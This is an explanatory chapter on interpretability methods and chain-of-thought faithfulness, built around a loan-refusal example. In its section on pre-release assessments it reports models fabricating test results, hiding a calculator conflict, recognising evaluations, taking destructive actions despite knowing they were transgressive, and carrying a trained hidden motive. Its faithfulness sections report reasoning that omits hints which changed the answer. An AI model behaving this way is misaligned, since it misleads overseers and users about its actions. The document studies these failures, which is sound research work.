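Removing the missed payments lowers the refusal score from 0.80 to 0.35, but this doesn't show what the model did with them. It may have treated them as evidence about repayment, or used them to infer something else about the applicant, such as age or income. Researchers in what Atakishiyev and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining a model's inner workings. They have produced some convincing accounts of how a model reached a particular answer, and Anthropic now uses their methods to examine new models before release. The methods still fail often, and they require access that most lenders don't have.

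### Activations and neurons

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while it processes a text. They change with every text, whereas the weights stay the same. They include the vectors that each layer passes to the next and the outputs of the model's neurons. The neurons are in a part of each layer called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately after the attention step. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and outputs a single number, which is usually small unless the sum is large.

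Most neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated things. This makes a refusal much harder to explain than if one neuron responded to missed payments and another to a short time in a job. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mixture partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. This works because any one text involves only a few of the concepts.

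### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes an activation vector x, converts it into a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is the strength of one feature. The matching column of W₂ is the feature's direction, meaning the change it makes to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the loss

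L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use all its features at once, which would give an accurate copy that was no easier to read. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions.

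Suppose a tiny model has activations of only two numbers but has to represent three concepts. Missed payments add (1, 0) to the activation, a short time in the job adds (−0.6, 0.8), and poetry adds (−0.6, −0.8). A simple autoencoder measures how far the activation extends in each direction.

| Text mentions | Activation | Missed payments | Short time in the job | Poetry | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
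|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Short time in the job | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Both | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | (0.16, 0.32) | 0.288 |

The autoencoder handles each factor perfectly when it appears alone. When an application has both, the two directions partly cancel, so both features are too weak and the rebuilt activation is wrong. Training could adjust the weights to get this combination right, but no autoencoder of this form can get every combination right with three concepts in two dimensions.

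The loss does not refer to concepts, so researchers label the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate each one, or by having a language model read them. A label such as "missed payments" is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call some of their labels "very rough interpretations".

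### From features to a graph

A list of active features shows what a model represents at one point in the calculation, but not how this leads to the answer. To trace the steps, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the vectors at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

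ŷₗ = Σ Wₖₗ aₖ, summed over every layer k up to and including l

Here ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, aₖ is the list of features at layer k, and Wₖₗ is the table of weights connecting the two. The training loss again combines the prediction error with a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at each token.

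Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose parts are easier to interpret than neurons. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction, called an error node, for whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each step, and they copy the attention shares from the original model. The output then matches the original's exactly. But two models can give the same output for different reasons, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

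An attribution graph shows which features drive which others in this corrected copy. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight between the two. If a "missed payments" feature had an activation of 2 and its connection to a "risky borrower" feature had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 1 to that feature. All the contributions to a feature add up to its input, so each step works like a scorecard.

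The graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. A pruning program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers combine related features by hand to make a diagram that people can follow.

### Switching features off and on

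Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to test it on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

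When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

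A medical example is closer to the loan decision, because the model had to weigh several facts about a person. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model was asked which one other symptom to check for, and it chose visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active. In the graph, pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Weaker features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

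Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This supports the explanation that the model had identified preeclampsia as the leading diagnosis and gallbladder disease as an alternative, and chose its question to check for preeclampsia. The input alone could not have confirmed this explanation.

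The same approach worked less well on the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome helped promote this answer, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses or had some other reason for asking about chest pain.

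Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published mainly successes, and say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some tests also required much stronger changes to the features than occurred naturally, which suggests the graphs missed other routes to the answer.

One known gap is that the graph does not explain attention. It shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", where the prompt already supplied the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it mattered mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out. In a loan application, a sentence could similarly affect the decision by directing attention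 to another sentence, and the graph would show it having little influence.

### Where the methods have fallen short

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. The number of features and the size of the penalty also affect the result. One autoencoder might have a single feature for missed payments, while another splits it into missed rent and missed card payments. Both could rebuild the activations well, so a lender could not treat either list as the model's true set of concepts.

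Simpler methods have also done better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations and of steering the model's output towards it. On two Gemma 2 models, sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the output best, and one of the best detection methods used the difference between the average activation for texts with the concept and the average for texts without it.

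A Google DeepMind team reported similar results in March 2025. It wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations fitted to labelled examples, did better than methods using sparse autoencoders. The team therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it kept them as one of its tools.

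Some researchers have questioned how widely these results apply. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed later in 2025 that autoencoders steer models much better when researchers choose features by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task, acting on concepts that are already known. A probe requires labelled examples, so the user must already know what to look for. A lender that suspects that its model penalises older applicants can train a probe for age. If the lender knows only that some refusals look strange, a list of the autoencoder's features may help it decide what to investigate.

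Lindsey and colleagues' work on false answers supports this argument. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. The researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names that suppress them. They concluded that Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model could not name one of his papers. When they strongly suppressed the features for familiar names, the model declined to answer. The researchers could find this mechanism without suspecting it in advance. But the account is incomplete, since activating "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

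This kind of discovery is slow. When Anthropic announced the work in 2025, it said that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. A loan application might be 1,000 words long, and a lender might refuse hundreds of people a week. Training the transcoder is also expensive, although the same transcoder can be used for any number of prompts.

### Training a model to describe activations

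The most active recent work aims to replace much of this labour with a second language model that puts activations into words. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, such as what the model has inferred about a person's job. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, with extra training. Researchers insert the activations into its prompt in place of certain tokens. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on about a million examples, which took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with eight billion parameters. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of the original model without further training.

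Early oracles generally read activations from one layer at a time, whereas an oracle tested in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that using several layers, more realistic training conversations and other changes made oracles only marginally more capable, though considerably more pleasant to use.

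Bauer and colleagues say invented details and vague answers are important problems with existing oracles. They also point out that oracles are hard to evaluate because an activation contains much of the original text. An oracle might recover the words "missed two payments" from the activation and infer that a lender would object. Its answer would be plausible and might be right, but it would not come from anything the lender's model had calculated about risk.

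Users cannot rely on an oracle's stated confidence either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that oracles usually overstate their confidence when they express it in words. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the responses agree. An oracle can also omit something that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So even if an oracle did not mention the applicant's age, age might still have played a part.

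Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits what they can learn to describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, their system compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the form in between is a piece of text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the activation h into a description z. Another copy, the reconstructor R, turns the description back into an activation. The two train together to minimise

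L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from the correct activations, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when its description lets the reconstructor match those activations more closely. Both copies first train on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The system scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, so the description still leaves out a substantial part of each activation.

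The loss rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often include details that are not in the text, and the rate of these errors did not fall during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. The descriptions were more accurate about general themes than about specific details, and statements that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check statements about the text against the text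 itself, but they have no such check for statements about the model's reasoning, which an explanation needs.

The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. Early, unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the activations repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model used it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

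Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of an activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But this worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

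### What Anthropic has found before releasing models

Anthropic has used these descriptions in several pre-release assessments. They could reveal problems that a model's answers and written reasoning leave out. During the assessment of Opus 4.6, testers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator program they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the program. An attribution graph supported this, as it showed features for numbers ending in 91 active from the original question onwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this sequence of using the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then a more resource-intensive method to test it.

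Safety assessments are less informative if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, reports signs of such recognition on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. It was below 1 per cent for real conversations on Anthropic's website.

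For these figures, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any of them referred to a test. Making the scenarios more realistic lowered the rate, as it should if the measure works. But some of the descriptions mention little more than the format of a coding test. A model can recognise that format without behaving differently because of it, and the percentages do not show how often its behaviour changed.

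Later assessments reported more serious behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more automated process. A Claude model with access to the descriptions searched transcripts flagged by Anthropic's monitoring for places where a model's activations differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

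In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the new version "wins decisively" in its tests, though it had no way to run any. Descriptions of the activations at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another transcript, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model, which responded well and encouraged the user to see a therapist. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the exchange as a graded exercise, though nobody in it had mentioned grading.

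Anthropic concluded that the findings were consistent with earlier models and raised no significant concern about misalignment, meaning a conflict between the model's aims and its developer's. The findings cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviours are, because they come from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. The activations also came from an early version of the model. Claude models wrote the descriptions, searched them and sorted the results, so a shared blind spot could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also examined the internals of its next model, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's system card, includes a section on the subject.

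A controlled test gives a better idea of how much such an examination might miss. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator then tried to identify the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions. Without them, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions clearly helped, but this is far from Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

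### What this would require in the loan example

To use these methods, the lender would need its model's weights so that it could record and change the activations. It could start by searching for features that are active on the sentence about missed payments and promote refusal. Finding them would not be enough, because a feature can be active without affecting the score.

The lender would then have to suppress these features while leaving the text of the application unchanged. If the score fell from 0.80 to about 0.35, as it does when the lender deletes the missed payments, this would be strong evidence that the missed payments affect the score through these features. If it fell only to 0.65, much of their effect would be passing through other parts of the model. Activating the same features in a copy of the application without missed payments should raise the score from 0.35 towards 0.80.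 The lender should also suppress some unrelated features of similar strength, because any large disturbance might lower the score. Finally, the lender would have to repeat the tests on other applications before generalising about the model.

This is a lot of work to confirm an influence that one edited application has already revealed. It would be more worthwhile for information that no single sentence contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context. Suppose the descriptions for many loan applications mentioned the applicant's likely gender. The lender could suppress the corresponding features and see whether the scores changed. If they did, the lender would have evidence of discrimination that it could not get by deleting a sentence. If they didn't, the model might represent gender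 without using it in the decision, or it might use gender through features that the lender had not found.

A lender that uses a hosted model can do none of this, because the activations stay on the vendor's servers. It cannot train a verbalizer either, because that requires a copy of the model. Testing an open-weight model instead would not help, since a different model can reach the same decision in a different way. The lender could ask the vendor to run the tests, and a written agreement under Article 25 of the EU AI Act might cover this, but the lender would then have to trust the vendor's results. Published release assessments are no substitute, because they cover problems such as deception and sabotage, not the reasons behind loan refusals.

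The lender could at least start if it used an open-weight model, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished systems for several such models. Anyone can try some of these systems on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. Running them still takes a lot of computation. Anthropic notes that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so describing each token of a 1,000-word application would produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. The lender would have to choose a few points in the text, look for recurring themes, and confirm them by suppressing features before putting any of them in a refusal letter.

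## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can be trusted

The lender could skip all these methods and ask the model why it scored the application at 0.80, which takes seconds and works through any vendor's interface. Suppose the model answers "insufficient income", although income was not a factor in this decision. The answer would still read like something a credit officer would write.

A model can give its reasons in a chain of thought before it answers, or in a self-explanation if someone asks for one afterwards. These are the easiest explanations to get. A chain of thought takes no extra work if the model writes one anyway, and a self-explanation takes one more request, whereas a single attribution graph can take hours of work.

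Neither a self-explanation nor a chain of thought is guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer. The model writes a self-explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. The model can draw on the vectors it calculated earlier, but it doesn't have to, and it may just as easily generate a reason that is common in refusal letters. A chain of thought can influence the answer, since the model generates each token from all the earlier ones. But those earlier tokens also include the application, so the missed payments can raise the score even if the reasoning never mentions them.

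A model can misdescribe how it did even a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits one column at a time and carrying the one.

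### The hint test

Researchers cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so they add an influence of their own. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The result is a ratio:

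faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The calculation excludes the 60 answers that the hint did not change.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning never mentioned the pattern and included detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

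Those models reasoned step by step only when a prompt asked them to. In 2025, Anthropic tested two newer models that their developers had trained to reason at length, and published the results as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Anthropic added six types of hint to questions from two academic benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

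*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of the answers it influenced. Rates ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Rates also varied greatly with the type of hint.

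| What the hint claimed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Tags in the text give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The two lowest rates are for hints that apply social pressure. That is discouraging for a lender, because a credit officer's note such as "I would refuse this one" is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key.

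The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study, 59 per cent in a 2025 study by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 75 per cent in Young's. Young suggests several reasons why his figure is higher than Anthropic's: his hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and the model that judged the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement. When he classified the same answers by a different procedure, the average for all 12 models rose from 70 to 83 per cent.

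The ratio also leaves out how often hints change a model's answer. Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar faithfulness rates, at 68 and 73 per cent, but hints changed about 45 per cent of Qwen's answers and only 20 per cent of MiniMax's. An unacknowledged hint therefore changed roughly 14 per cent of Qwen's hinted answers and 5 per cent of MiniMax's, a much larger difference than the one between their faithfulness rates.

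Users who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 answers influenced by a hint. In 55 per cent, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 12 per cent neither the reasoning nor the answer did. A keyword search is crude, because reasoning that mentions the professor may then dismiss the professor's opinion. Still, a lender that saves the model's final text but not its reasoning is probably discarding the more informative part.

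### Hints that arrive in emails and files

A model used at work may pick up hints from documents as well as from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, with hints that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. It was either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

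This test is stricter than the usual one because the reasoning had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, not just mention it. All 15 models did this less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it, and less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

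Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the preference from the material alone, and each was right more than 80 per cent of the time, so the models had not simply failed to understand the emails. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven of the 15, but in some cases this was because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. If the lender's system retrieved a branch manager's emails about an applicant, the model could follow the manager's opinion without recording that it had done so.

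### The dispute over what the hint test proves

Barez and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. They say an explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer, but need not describe every calculation. Each step should also affect the answer. A step is irrelevant if researchers can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer.

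By this standard, reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint. A model may miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. It must have reached 13 in a way the text does not describe. Barez and colleagues think the design of transformers partly explains this, because a model can work towards an answer along several routes at once while the text describes only one. In one of their examples, a model explains why the square root of 144 is 12. When researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12.

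They also argue that researchers rely on chains of thought too much. They sorted 1,000 recent papers that used the technique, with help from GPT-4o, and found that 217 had central claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of three of the 13 papers on law and finance.

Their paper first appeared in 2025, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replied to it that December. Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation has to leave things out, so it may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. They do not claim that all reasoning is faithful.

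If a model omits the hint only for brevity, some of its chains of thought should mention it when many are generated for the same question. In a test of this, a small Gemma model mentioned the professor hint in at least one of 16 attempts for nearly 90 per cent of questions, while two small Llama models each did so for less than 50 per cent. When the hint was in metadata tags or in black squares marking an option, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

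Their other experiment asked whether the reasoning helps to cause the answer even when it omits the hint. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted option given the question x and the chain of thought c, and let x′ and c′ be the versions with the hint. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted option's probability when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original question is kept but the old reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted option starts at a probability of 0.10. If the hint alone raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If the new reasoning alone raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

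With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Although the reasoning never mentioned the professor, it made the professor's answer more likely, so it did more than justify a decision the model had already made. One weakness is that they used a language model to detect mentions of the hint, and its labels often differed from their own. When they repeated two related tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

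This is good evidence that reasoning text can contribute to a model's answer, but it is little help to anyone who needs the reasons for a decision. Someone reading that reasoning would still not learn about the professor. If a refusal letter leaves out the factor that decided the case, it doesn't help the applicant that researchers would call the letter incomplete rather than unfaithful.

The two sides disagree less about difficult problems. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, its answer has to depend on what it wrote. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may be more faithful in such cases and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. But they note that some models also do better when they generate meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation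 rather than from what the text says.

The lender can get a rough idea of which case applies by asking the model for a score without any reasoning. If the score is still 0.80, the model did not need the reasoning to reach it, so the lender has less cause to trust the stated reasons. The model may well be able to score a short application with two obvious problems this way, but it would probably need the reasoning to reconcile three years of a small firm's accounts.

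### Predicting the answers to changed inputs

The hint test works only if hints change a model's answers, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that they do so less often as models improve. It quotes Anthropic's admission, in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The paper's own test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related inputs, so it does not depend on fooling the model.

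This test exposes the false reason in the loan example. Someone who believed the model refused the loan because of insufficient income would expect a higher income to help and changes to the other factors to make little difference. The lender can check both expectations by running edited applications.

| Change to the application | Prediction from "insufficient income" | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
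| Income doubled | Granted | 0.80 | Refused |
| Missed payments removed | Refused | 0.35 | Granted |
| Longer time in the job | Refused | 0.60 | Refused |

The first two predictions are wrong. The third is right only by luck, so a lender that checked only that one might have concluded that the explanation was sound. Editing the factor that the explanation names is usually the most informative test, and the lender should try more than one value in case income matters only above or below a certain level.

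The hint test would not have detected this error, because it could show whether the model acknowledges a credit officer's note but not whether income affected the score. Comparing the self-explanation with the chain of thought might not help either, because the model could have written about income in both.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about described cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed in one or two details. They did this both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

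gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. A perfect explanation would score 100 per cent, and one that made predictions worse would score below zero.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. In absolute terms, they raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Part of the shortfall from 100 per cent was unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78 per cent. That model's explanations produced a gain of 36 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

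Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle is respectable, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

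The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas like this one, at 6 per cent, and highest for diagnosing diabetes, at 43 per cent. None of the tasks involved loan decisions, but judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year was fairly close. On that task, misleading explanations were more common when the second case differed in education level or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and there was little sign that they were hiding a bias.

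All of these predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people as well. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, their results were also positive.

### Training models to explain themselves accurately

Developers might improve self-explanations by training models to answer questions about their own behaviour, using answers that researchers have checked. Most attempts have used questions with hints, because researchers can remove a hint to see whether it changed the model's answer. The improvements have not transferred well to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

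To get more varied training material, Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused the error.

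They used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models. Each model saw its own earlier response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved considerably, including on prompts from a different source and on hint questions, which were not part of the training. After training, the models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which made its predictions just by reading the same conversations.

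Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of a given edit is of limited use, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. A model that could name a cause nobody had thought to test would be more useful. But when they trained models to write open-ended explanations, the results were mixed. Only the larger model became better at recognising that a hint had influenced it. Explanations of other behaviour helped weaker models make predictions but misled stronger ones with confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

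It is also unclear whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider could not learn. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared each model's self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The self-explanations had an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained a Qwen and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. The Qwen model predicted the Llama model's behaviour as well as the Llama model predicted its own, and vice versa. The two studies used different tasks, so both results could be right, but any advantage from inside information appears to be small.

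Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, but none of these tools for reading activations made its predictions more accurate either. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never included the causal link between the two.

### Whether models justify decisions equally well for everyone

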